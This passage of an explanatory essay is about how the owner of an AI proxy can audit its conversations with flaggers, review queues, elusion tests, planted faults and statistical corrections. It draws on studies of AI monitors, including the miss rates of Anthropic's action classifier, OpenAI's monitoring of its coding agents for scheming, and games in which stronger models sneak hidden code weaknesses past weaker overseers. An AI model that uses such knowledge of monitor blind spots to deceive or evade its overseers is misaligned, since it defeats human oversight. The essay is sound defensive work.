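Suppose a flagger has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 100 of the day's million conversations are faulty. It flags 90 of the faulty conversations and 1% of the 999,900 sound ones, which is 9,999. The owner then has 10,089 conversations to read, of which fewer than 1% are faulty. At two minutes each, one day's flagged conversations take 336 hours to read, or 84 days of work for someone who reads four hours a day.

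The general formula for the share of marked conversations that are faulty, called precision, is

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are faulty), r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. The low precision comes mainly from the base rate. If 1% of conversations were faulty instead of 0.01%, the same flagger would mark 9,000 faulty conversations and 9,900 sound ones, and nearly half of its marks would be right. As a proxy improves, its flagger's precision falls, even though the flagger works exactly as before.

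To cut the queue to 120 without losing any of the 90 faulty conversations, the flagger could raise only 30 false alarms a day. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%, more than 300 times lower than 1%. Better recall would not reduce the workload, because a flagger that caught all 100 faults would add ten conversations to a queue of more than 10,000.

| Recall and false-alarm rate | Faulty conversations marked | Sound conversations marked | Precision | Reading time a day |
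|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% and 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 90% and 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 36 hours |
| 90% and 0.003% | 90 | 30 | 75% | 4 hours |

Even the flagger in the first row is far better than no flagger. If the owner read a random 120 of its 10,089 marked conversations each day, they would come across about one serious fault a day instead of one every 83 days. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first should do better still. But with 119 sound conversations for each faulty one, the owner may overlook faults, because people more often miss things they rarely see, as the radiologists in the breast-screening study did.

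The owner can also point the flagger at a smaller group. Suppose all 100 faults are false promises in the 10,000 conversations that involve money. If the flagger checks only those, it marks 90 faulty conversations and 99 sound ones. A person can read these 189 in a little over six hours. But the flagger will miss any faults in the conversations it doesn't check.

### Adding a second stage

Another way to shorten the queue is to run a second flagger on everything the first one marks. If it also has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it passes on 81 of the 90 faulty conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 sound ones. The owner then has 181 cases to read, which takes six hours, and almost half of them are faulty. However, the second flagger drops nine faulty conversations that the first one caught. A second stage of this kind can never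 raise recall, because it checks only what the first stage has marked.

The calculation depends on the two flaggers making unrelated mistakes, and they probably don't. The sound conversations that reach the second stage are the ones the first flagger flagged by mistake. One might contain a joke about a full refund, or a real discount the owner agreed to last week and never wrote down. A second flagger that lacks the same fact will probably make the same mistake. If it repeated 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, the queue would hold 1,081 conversations and take 36 hours to read. Using a different AI model may help less than it seems, since models can share errors.

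Auto mode has two deliberately similar stages. In the first, a model decides whether to block an action, without reasoning and with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model receives the same material again and reasons step by step. This can correct a hasty judgement, but it can't supply facts missing from that material. The second stage reduces false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

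Using two stages also saves money, because only a small share of the traffic needs the expensive check. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting dangerous information out of Claude. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce 3,800 refusals, though some of these may be correct rather than false alarms. The newer version screens all traffic with a probe of the model's internal activity that needs very little computing, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious exchanges. This adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses far fewer requests.

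### What companies report about their flaggers

The 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' coding sessions. If a proxy's flagger had the same error rates per conversation, it would mark 83 faulty conversations and about 4,000 sound ones a day, and reading them all would take 136 hours. If the 0.4% applied to each reply instead, and each conversation had ten replies, about 39,000 sound conversations a day would contain at least one false alarm. An owner comparing flaggers should therefore check whether their error rates are per message or per conversation.

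The 17% miss rate is much less certain, because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test the classifier on. With the usual margin of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to notice. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, so tests on artificial cases may make a classifier look better than it is.

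In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but that request did not cover overwriting the code's shared history. A proxy's flagger could easily make the same kind of mistake. It might detect a refund promise but let it pass because the owner once allowed a refund for a different course.

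OpenAI has reported on a much larger deployment, which monitors coding agents inside the company rather than conversations with the public. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March 2026 its monitor had covered tens of millions of the agents' sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff testing the system. No real session triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

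If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce no more than 50 alerts, which one person could read in under two hours. The low number of alerts doesn't show that the monitor catches most serious faults, because a monitor that missed nine problems in ten would also produce few alerts.

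OpenAI's best evidence about what the monitor misses is that it flagged every incident employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they happen to notice. The monitor could still have missed many incidents that no employee noticed, so the share of incidents it catches remains unknown.

Social media platforms publish error rates because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges them to. The European Commission requires reports to include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, and since the second half of 2025 platforms have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports of this kind from eight platforms. Five of them gave these figures for user content:

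| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and it is nearly useless when faults are rare. In the running example, a flagger that never marked anything would be 99.99% accurate, while the flagger with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would be only 99.0% accurate. For the same reason, YouTube can report accuracy of almost 99% with recall close to zero, and Facebook can report accuracy that rounds to 100% while missing nearly half of what it was looking for.

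The recall figures have a different problem because the platforms may define recall differently. TikTok reported recall of 93.8%, and Social Media Today gives the same number as the share of violating content that TikTok's software dealt with without human review. If these are the same figure, TikTok counted only violations that software or a person had found, so a harmful video that both missed would not lower its recall. YouTube's recall figure of 0.15% is also hard to take literally. Ofcom reports that software first detected 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2023, so the 0.15% may cover only decisions that software made entirely on its own, or it may be an error.

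Trujillo and colleagues found other reasons for caution. YouTube's report listed about 30 million actions it took against user content on its own initiative, while the EU's public database of moderation decisions contained about 170,000. Only Facebook and Instagram gave error rates for all 24 official EU languages. A proxy that talks to people in several languages also needs separate error rates for each, because good results in English can hide poor ones in Greek.

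TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. That is around 575,000 removals a day, roughly the scale of the running example. TikTok still reported 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. So software has reduced the need for moderators, but the remaining work still takes far more than one person.

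Appeals give some idea of how often moderation goes wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. These are mostly cases in which a platform wrongly took action, because people appeal when their own post disappears and nobody appeals against a fault the software missed.

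### What to read first

If the queue holds more conversations than the owner can read in a day, its order determines which faults the owner reads about. Taking the oldest case first is simple but can be harmful. Ofcom gives the example of a dangerous post spreading to millions of people while moderators work through older, mostly harmless reports. Meta instead ranks posts by how likely they are to break the rules, how severe the harm would be and how quickly people are sharing them.

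For a proxy, reach has to mean the number of conversations that contain nearly the same statement. Ofcom points out that limiting the number of viewers matters less in private conversations, where a message usually has one recipient. But a single cause can produce the same false promise in thousands of conversations. The owner should therefore rank a marked conversation higher if many others contain nearly the same statement, and read only one or two of them. If 3,000 marked conversations quote last year's price, reading two may be enough to decide what to do about the rest.

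Ranking conversations by score alone gives too little weight to urgency. The ranking should reflect how much harm the owner would prevent by reading a conversation now instead of tomorrow. Suppose one conversation is 90% likely to contain a wrong price, and correcting it costs $20 today or tomorrow. Reading it today gains nothing. Another is 50% likely to contain a false refund promise that will lead the customer to spend $600 tonight, so reading it today prevents an expected loss of $300. A third is only 5% likely to be faulty, but the proxy may have told someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The owner should read that one first, even though its score is the lowest.

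This is also a reason to use different thresholds for different harms. TSPA suggests accepting more false alarms where a miss could mean serious physical harm. An owner might reserve 40 of the 120 readings for possible danger to someone, even if only two of the 40 turn out to be real, and use the other 80 for promises about money. This would lower the owner's overall precision, but the time would still be well spent. TSPA's guide describes the share of reviews that lead to action as a common measure of efficiency, but an owner who tried only to maximise it would drop the safety readings.

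Ordering the queue well doesn't help a person find problems in conversations that never enter it. Ofcom says that on most platforms, moderators see only what software has flagged or somebody has reported. A proxy's owner who did the same would learn about problems in low-scoring conversations only through complaints, so the owner should still choose some of each day's readings at random.

### When escalating more makes things worse

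An owner with time to spare may want to lower the threshold and read more. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens if the reader gets tired. He took 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled each as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Simple rules scored the risk of the clear cases from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions below the threshold went ahead, and the others went to a simulated reviewer.

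The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the chance falls to 20% by the 65th review. Turan then tried different thresholds to see how many dangerous actions got through, either because the software let them pass or because the tired reviewer approved them.

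| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when escalating everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse each time, because reviewing safe actions left less attention for dangerous ones. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, and he says the result follows from that assumption. With a reviewer who never tired, escalating everything would have caught every dangerous action.

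The figure of about two thirds doesn't apply to a proxy either. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous, so a good guard had to escalate a large share of them. In the running example, only 0.01% of conversations are faulty. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had an AI model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, the reviewers agreed only moderately, and the majority label matched his 74% of the time.

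There is better evidence that reviewers miss more as they keep reading than there is for the exact numbers. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, those who met the dangerous command late in a session caught it less often. Turan expects real reviewers to let more through than his did, because his starts out perfect. The modest conclusion for an owner is that they should stop reading when attention fades, put the most serious cases at the start of a sitting, and not assume that an extra hour of marked conversations adds protection without any drawback. The length of the queue is also a security concern, since an attacker could try to overload the person reading it.

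### When the proxy should ask

A flagger picks out conversations from outside the proxy, but the proxy can also pass a decision to the owner before it replies. Most simply, it can ask whenever it is unsure. This relies on the proxy's estimate of its own confidence, which Baidya and colleagues warn can be poor, especially in weaker models. For example, if the proxy is confident in a wrong version of the refund policy, it will not ask the owner about it.

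A written rule about authority is more dependable. Auto mode's classifier treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. The equivalent for a proxy would be a list of commitments it may make alone, such as quoting a current price, with the owner's agreement required for any others.

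Even a sensible rule can produce too many questions. If one conversation in 1,000 led to a question, the owner would face 1,000 a day, or more than 33 hours of work at two minutes each. The owner would also have to fit these answers into the same four hours as the marked conversations. In most cases the proxy should therefore decline, or tell the other person that it cannot promise a refund, instead of waiting for an answer. It should ask the owner only when refusing would do serious harm or lose something the owner cares about.

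Auto mode shows how software can settle most cases without a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually takes one extra attempt instead of a person's time. The agent stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, the session ends.

This rule could greatly reduce the owner's work if applied to a proxy, but again only if errors are unrelated. With ten million replies a day and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, the flagger would wrongly block 40,000 replies. If each new attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of another false block, three in a row would happen less than once a day. If each reworded reply instead had a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked again, three in a row would happen 10,000 times a day. The owner would have to try the rule on real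 conversations to find out which figure is closer.

### Early warning during a conversation

A warning is most useful while there is still time to change the outcome. Baidya and colleagues studied how early software can warn of failure in customer support, appointment booking, requests for charity donations and two kinds of AI agent task. They had three AI models read failed conversations and tasks and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were highly relevant. On average, the first such turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through. Human ratings of 50 cases showed the same pattern.

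In customer support, the first highly relevant turn came 73% of the way through the conversation. In a five-minute conversation with turns of equal length, that would leave about 80 seconds. An owner who needs two minutes to read the conversation would still be reading when it ended, even if they started immediately.

Software can warn the owner sooner if the owner accepts more mistakes. A simple monitor that tried to predict the outcome from every turn tended to give early warnings, but it was at most 69.5% accurate on customer support conversations. A monitor that also looked for the few turns most indicative of the outcome reached 81.3% under the same stopping rule, but its warnings came later. Baidya and colleagues then added a single setting that lets the user choose between early and accurate warnings without retraining the monitor. A proxy's owner could choose early warnings for conversations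 about someone's safety and accurate ones for complaints about a course.

The owner will rarely be able to step in, so an early warning should usually trigger an immediate automatic response. The software could stop the proxy from making further commitments in that conversation, or have it tell the other person that a human will reply the next day. The monitor has to be fast for this to work. The small monitor took 34 to 112 milliseconds per check, which nobody would notice in a text chat, while GPT-5.2 took about three to four seconds.

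Most failures in these tests were things like an unsolved problem or a failed booking, which tend to develop over several turns. But a false promise can appear in one sentence of an otherwise pleasant conversation, without any warning in earlier turns, so the flagger has to check each reply before the proxy sends it.

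## Finding out what the software misses

If a flagger marks few conversations, the owner cannot tell from the queue whether the proxy is behaving well or the flagger is missing most of what goes wrong. In the running example, if an update halved the flagger's recall, the flagger would mark 45 faulty conversations a day instead of 90, and the owner might conclude that the proxy had improved.

Lawyers know this problem well. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds, often out of millions, and law firms use software to find them. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%. Law firms have since developed ways to test how much a search missed, and a proxy's owner can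 use some of them.

### Reading conversations the flagger did not mark

The most direct test is to read a random sample of the conversations the software didn't mark. Lawyers call this an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a proxy, it is the share of unmarked conversations that are faulty. With 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the software leaves ten faulty conversations a day among 989,911 unmarked ones, or about 1 in 99,000.

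An owner who reads 3,000 unmarked conversations, which takes 25 days, will most likely find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the upper limit on missed faulty conversations is then about 990 a day, at 95% confidence. If the flagger catches 90 a day, its recall could still be anywhere from 8% to 100%. Even a flagger that missed all 100 faults each day would pass this test about three times in four. To lower the limit to ten a day, the owner would have to read about 297,000 unmarked conversations without finding a fault, which would take nearly seven years. If the flagger missed ten a day, a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing no faults.

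The test is more informative for law firms because they look for things that are much more common. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and the software sets 491,500 aside. Reviewers read 1,500 of those and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.67%. That suggests the software missed about 3,290 relevant documents, for a recall of 67%, but the true recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. The range is this wide even though relevant documents are 200 times as common here as faults are in the running example.

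The example also shows why a low elusion rate can be misleading. Elusion is a share of everything the software set aside, while recall is a share of everything it should have found, so 0.67% elusion does not mean 99.3% recall. A flagger that missed every fault in the running example would have an elusion rate of only 0.01%.

Some early work on legal searches settled on samples of 2,399 documents, which measure elusion to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes the resulting "odd fixation" on that number. For the proxy, two percentage points would be almost 20,000 conversations a day.

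The owner could instead review the unmarked conversations that seem most likely to be faulty. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested a similar idea on two small AI models in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They gave each model 5,694 risky prompts five times, then tried every prompt 150 times. With the model Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe answers in the five tries, but 790 of these produced at least one in the longer test. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, at 7.5%, so a short test can measure the average well and still miss many of the prompts that can produce unsafe answers.

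Broadwater and Broadwater also trained software on the first five answers to predict which clean-looking prompts would fail later. The tenth of these prompts that the software ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for the other model, Gemma. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because the AI judge that labelled the answers agreed with a human on only 80% of a test set, and one wrong label in 150 is enough to count a prompt as a failure.

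If a ranking worked as well on unmarked conversations as it did for Qwen, the owner's chance of reading a faulty one would rise from 1 in 99,000 to about 1 in 39,000, which is still far too low to help someone who reads 120 a day. The ranking is more useful for automatic tests, where software can ask the proxy the riskiest questions hundreds of times before the owner reads anything.

### Faults that get lost after the flagger

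An elusion test covers only the conversations the flagger didn't mark. It doesn't cover faults the owner misses by wrongly clearing a marked conversation or never reaching it in the queue. If the owner reads a random 120 of the day's marked conversations, the test covers the ten faults the flagger missed, but not the roughly 89 others left unread in the queue.

The law firm Redgrave encountered wrongly cleared documents in a study published in June 2026. A team of 24 people reviewed documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, using software that learned from their decisions. An elusion test, which sampled the documents the software had set aside, found nothing relevant and so put recall at 100%. When an expert read a random sample of the whole archive without knowing how the team had classified the documents, recall came out at 64%. According to Redgrave, quoted in ACEDS's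 *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents, which were then left out of both the results and the pile that the elusion test sampled. The software also learned from those mistakes.

The ACEDS article was written by someone who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests of what the other side hands over. But judges in two large US cases, over assaults on Uber passengers and insulin prices, also refused to accept an elusion test alone. Both required samples from the documents that reviewers had accepted, from those they had rejected and from those nobody had read.

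A proxy's owner can do the same by having someone else reread a sample of the conversations the owner has cleared, without knowing the original verdicts. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this kind of blind reading, followed by a second look at any disagreements, this time with the verdicts visible, and a log of every changed answer.

The share of faulty conversations the system catches is the share the flagger marks multiplied by the share of those the owner recognises. If the flagger marks 90% and the owner reads everything it marks but recognises a third of the faulty conversations, the system catches 30%. A third is what the average doctor recognised in the trial of AI-drafted messages. Improving the flagger to 99% would raise the system's catch to 33%. If the owner learned to recognise two thirds instead, it would rise to 60%.

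### Planting faults on purpose

Real faults are so rare that to collect 200 by random reading, the owner would have to read about two million conversations, which would take 46 years. The owner can instead use a seeded test, in which someone makes up conversations with known faults, plants them among the real ones and counts how many the flagger marks. If it marks 180 out of 200, its recall is probably between 85% and 93%.

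A simple way to plant a case is to take a real, sound conversation and change one reply so that it contains a false promise. The rest stays realistic, so the flagger cannot detect the case from the style of an invented customer. Whoever sets up the flagger should not use the planted cases to adjust its rules or threshold. Ahmadia and colleagues give the same advice for legal software, because a system tends to look better on the examples used to adjust it.

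The range of 85% to 93% applies only to faults like the planted ones. If half of the real faults are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the flagger catches only 20% of those, its overall recall is 55%, even though its test result is 90%. Anthropic's coding classifier, for example, did better on artificial cases than on real ones. The owner should therefore base some planted cases on complaints and refund disputes, which include faults nobody would have invented.

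Airports have used seeded tests on human baggage screeners for many years. Their threat image projection systems insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a set threshold.

Screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether scores on these images were meaningful in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also compared the scores of 474 screeners with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who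 scored better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was weaker, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

A proxy's owner can also run a covert test, in which someone poses as a customer and tries to talk the proxy into a refund that the owner does not offer. If the proxy agrees, the flagger should mark the conversation. This takes more work than editing a transcript, but the fault is more likely to resemble those that real customers encounter because the proxy produces it itself.

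Airports plant the images to test screeners, and the owner needs a similar test. If an assistant plants faults in 2.9% of the conversations the owner reads, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the owner will see three or four a day. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images were enough to tell better screeners from worse ones fairly reliably, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. At three a day, the owner would see 100 planted faults in about five weeks. An owner who caught 80 of them would know that they recognise roughly 71% to 87% of such faults, and could use that result to correct what they learn from random reading.

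Planted cases can also help people notice rare faults. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, without raising more false alarms. In further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. An owner who sees only planted refund promises may therefore get better at noticing refund promises but not dangerous medical advice, so the planted cases should include both. The assistant also needs to keep a list of the planted cases so that the owner doesn't respond to them as if they were real.

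### Correcting the flagger's count

Once the owner knows how often the flagger is wrong, they can use its marks to estimate how many conversations are faulty. Suppose it marks 3% of conversations, with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. Medical statisticians would describe it as having 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The marked share m consists of real faults and false alarms:

m = b × r + (1 − b) × f

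where b is the true fault rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests:

b = (m − f) / (r − f)

The corrected rate here is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Almost two thirds of the marks are false alarms, so an owner who took the 3% at face value would think the proxy was nearly three times as bad as it is.

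Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the flagger's total without separate estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate. The owner reads a random sample, compares their own verdicts with the flagger's, and adjusts the total by the average difference. Suppose the flagger marks 10% of a million conversations. In a random sample of 500, it marks 52, while the owner finds 45 faulty conversations. The flagger overcounts by 7 in 500, or 1.4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 8.6%.

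The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The owner would have estimated 9.0% from the 500 readings alone, with a margin of 2.5 points, and would have had to read nearly 1,600 conversations to get the same margin without the flagger. The flagger's verdicts help because they mostly agree with the owner's, so the owner has to estimate only the disagreements.

### Why the corrections fail when faults are rare

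Both methods work badly in the running example, where only 100 conversations in a million are faulty and the flagger raises 9,999 false alarms. The Rogan–Gladen estimator subtracts one large number from another to find a very small one. If the owner assumes a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and is off by a hundredth of a percentage point, the answer changes completely:

| True false-alarm rate | Conversations marked | Estimated faulty conversations a day |
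|---|---:|---:|
| 0.99% | 9,989 | −12 |
| 1.00% | 10,089 | 100 |
| 1.01% | 10,189 | 212 |

To measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, the owner would have to check about 3.8 million fault-free conversations by hand. Errors in recall matter much less. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) analysed how assuming the wrong error rates for an AI judge distorts an estimate. By their formula, when one conversation in 10,000 is faulty, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate about 10,000 times as much as an equal mistake in recall.

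Prediction-powered inference does no better. A sample of 500 would typically contain five false alarms and no faults, which gives an estimate close to the true 100 a day. But with four false alarms the estimate would be about 2,100, and with six it would be about −1,900. Newer versions of the method reduce this problem by giving an unhelpful judge less weight, but the owner then learns no more than they could have by reading the sample themselves.

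Shen and colleagues' formulas also measure how much the flagger's verdicts improve the owner's estimate. If the owner learns the flagger's error rates only from the 120 random conversations they read each day, a million verdicts help about as much as reading one more conversation a day. If the owner knew both error rates exactly, the same verdicts would help as much as reading about 8,000 more a day. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on knowing the false-alarm rate.

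The owner can avoid this difficulty by sampling the marked conversations and counting the real faults among them. Suppose they read a random sample of 1,200 marked conversations over ten days and find 11 faults. That suggests about 92 faulty conversations among the 10,089 marked each day. If tests show that the flagger catches 90% of planted faults, the total is about 103 a day, with a likely range of 50 to 185. The owner would need to read about 110,000 conversations to get a similar result by sampling from all of them. This estimate assumes that the owner recognises every fault and that the flagger catches real faults at the same rate as planted ones. It leaves out any kind of fault that the flagger never marks.

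### Newer ways to measure rare failures

Shen and colleagues propose a compromise for owners with few human verdicts. Their method estimates the fault rate, recall and false-alarm rate together, but limits the last two to values that are plausible given the human verdicts. This keeps a small, unrepresentative sample from producing absurd results. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't sort the answers into groups. A version that sorts answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

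These gains are smaller than they sound, because a 30% lower squared error is only a 16% smaller typical error. If the allowed range is wrong, the estimate stays wrong however many conversations the owner adds. The method would help an owner learn more from a few hundred readings when faults are fairly common, but it would not make a fault rate of one in 10,000 easy to measure.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) take a very different approach in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. Developers often retrain a model to make a certain failure rarer, and it may become too rare to measure. If two thousand attempts contain no failures either before or after the retraining, nobody can tell whether it helped. ALE makes the failure common again, measures how often it occurs, and works backwards to estimate the rate that was too low to measure.

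The method compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word before and after retraining. It then reverses the change and exaggerates it, which produces a version of the model that fails often. In the main example, the model had to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information about them. The version Reichherzer and colleagues selected failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. They also used the word probabilities to work out how fast the failure rate changes as the exaggeration grows. If the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line, they can extend that line back to the real model:

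ln P(real) = ln P(exaggerated) − steps × slope

Suppose each step back divides the failure rate by five. Five and a half steps would then cut a 12% rate to about 0.0017%, or one failure in 58,000 attempts.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts from far larger samples, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000, which would be ten conversations a day in the running example. It needs about 1,000 labelled answers, which an owner could check in eight or nine days. But one estimate was five times too high, and another was about an eighth of the true rate.

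Few owners could run this test themselves, because it requires the word probabilities from both versions of the model. A company such as Delphi could run it if it had access to those probabilities, and an owner could ask for the results. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Their method estimates how often a model fails when it gets the same request repeatedly, but a proxy's customers all ask in different ways. The method also requires someone to define the failure in advance, so it cannot reveal new kinds.

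### How good are AI checkers?

These difficulties do not mean that the owner should rely on people instead. Redgrave also had an AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, classify the same 45,004 documents. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the AI found 88% of the relevant documents, while the human team found 64%. The AI workflow took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. But the AI raised more false alarms. Of the documents it flagged, 29% were relevant, compared with 39% for the team.

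Keeling helped run the study, and his account appears on the website of the company that sells the tool. Still, the task was difficult because the AI had to identify documents that contained evidence about compliance with federal rules, not just documents on a topic. The result also agrees with Anthropic's trial, in which a classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than human testers did.

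Cameron points out a weakness in the study's benchmark in the commentary *Gen AI TAR*. One expert read a sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant, and Redgrave measured both the AI and the team against his judgments. The expert then reviewed 151 documents that he had rejected but the AI had marked relevant, this time with the AI's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If those ten changes were correct, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. No second expert checked whether the AI's reasons had misled him.

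Nobody rechecked the documents that the expert and the AI had both rejected. If both overlooked the same kind of document, the error would not show up in the study's results, and both would look better than they were. A proxy's owner who checks the flagger's verdicts has the same problem. The owner should write down their own verdict before reading the software's explanation, and occasionally ask another person to judge conversations that both the owner and the software passed.

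### When the proxy and the checker share a blind spot

A proxy and its flagger may run on the same AI model or on similar ones. If that model misunderstands a condition in the refund policy, the proxy may make a false promise and the flagger may approve it for the same reason. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

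A flagger from another company shares fewer of the AI's mistakes, but it still shares some. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

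Shared blind spots can also make an estimate of the total number of faults too low. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many turn up in a second catch. An owner could do the same with two flaggers. Suppose one finds 72 real faults, the other finds 60, and 54 are on both lists. If the two miss faults independently, the estimated total is 72 × 60 / 54, or 80. But if there are another 20 faults that neither model can recognise, the calculation still gives 80. A third similar model would not find them either.

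Seeded tests are more useful here if the planted cases come from the proxy's own mistakes. A flagger may easily catch an absurd promise that a person invented but miss a reasonable-sounding one that the proxy made. Covert tests and complaints both reveal such mistakes, and complaints have the further advantage that a person noticed the problem, rather than an AI model.

### Weaker checkers and stronger proxies

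Owners have a reason to choose a flagger less capable than the proxy, because small models are much cheaper to run. Shen and colleagues' tests offer little guidance on whether that is safe, because in the main experiments their AI judges were all much larger than the models they judged.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another, such as a hidden weakness in code. They measured the models' general ability on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%, the overseer succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

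The models in those games were trying to deceive their overseers, whereas most of a proxy's false promises are probably honest mistakes. Checking a promise can also be much easier than holding the conversation. A small model with the current price list can detect that a far more capable proxy has quoted last year's price. Advice to someone in distress is harder to check, because the fault may be a warning that the proxy left out. An owner could therefore use the small model to check prices and refunds, and pay for a stronger one in conversations where someone might come to harm.

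## Problems that show only across many conversations

Even a flagger that judged every conversation correctly would miss faults that show only across several conversations. Suppose a podcaster's proxy offers a company the chance to be the show's only sponsor in March. The podcaster would be glad to make that offer once. If the proxy makes it to forty companies, each transcript still looks fine, but the podcaster can honor at most one of the offers.

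Some of these faults don't involve a promise. The proxy may give discounts more readily in English than in Spanish, or its opinions may move a little further from the owner's each month. It may also recommend the same diet book in 300,000 conversations a day. Each recommendation could be reasonable, but the owner may never have meant to promote one book on that scale.

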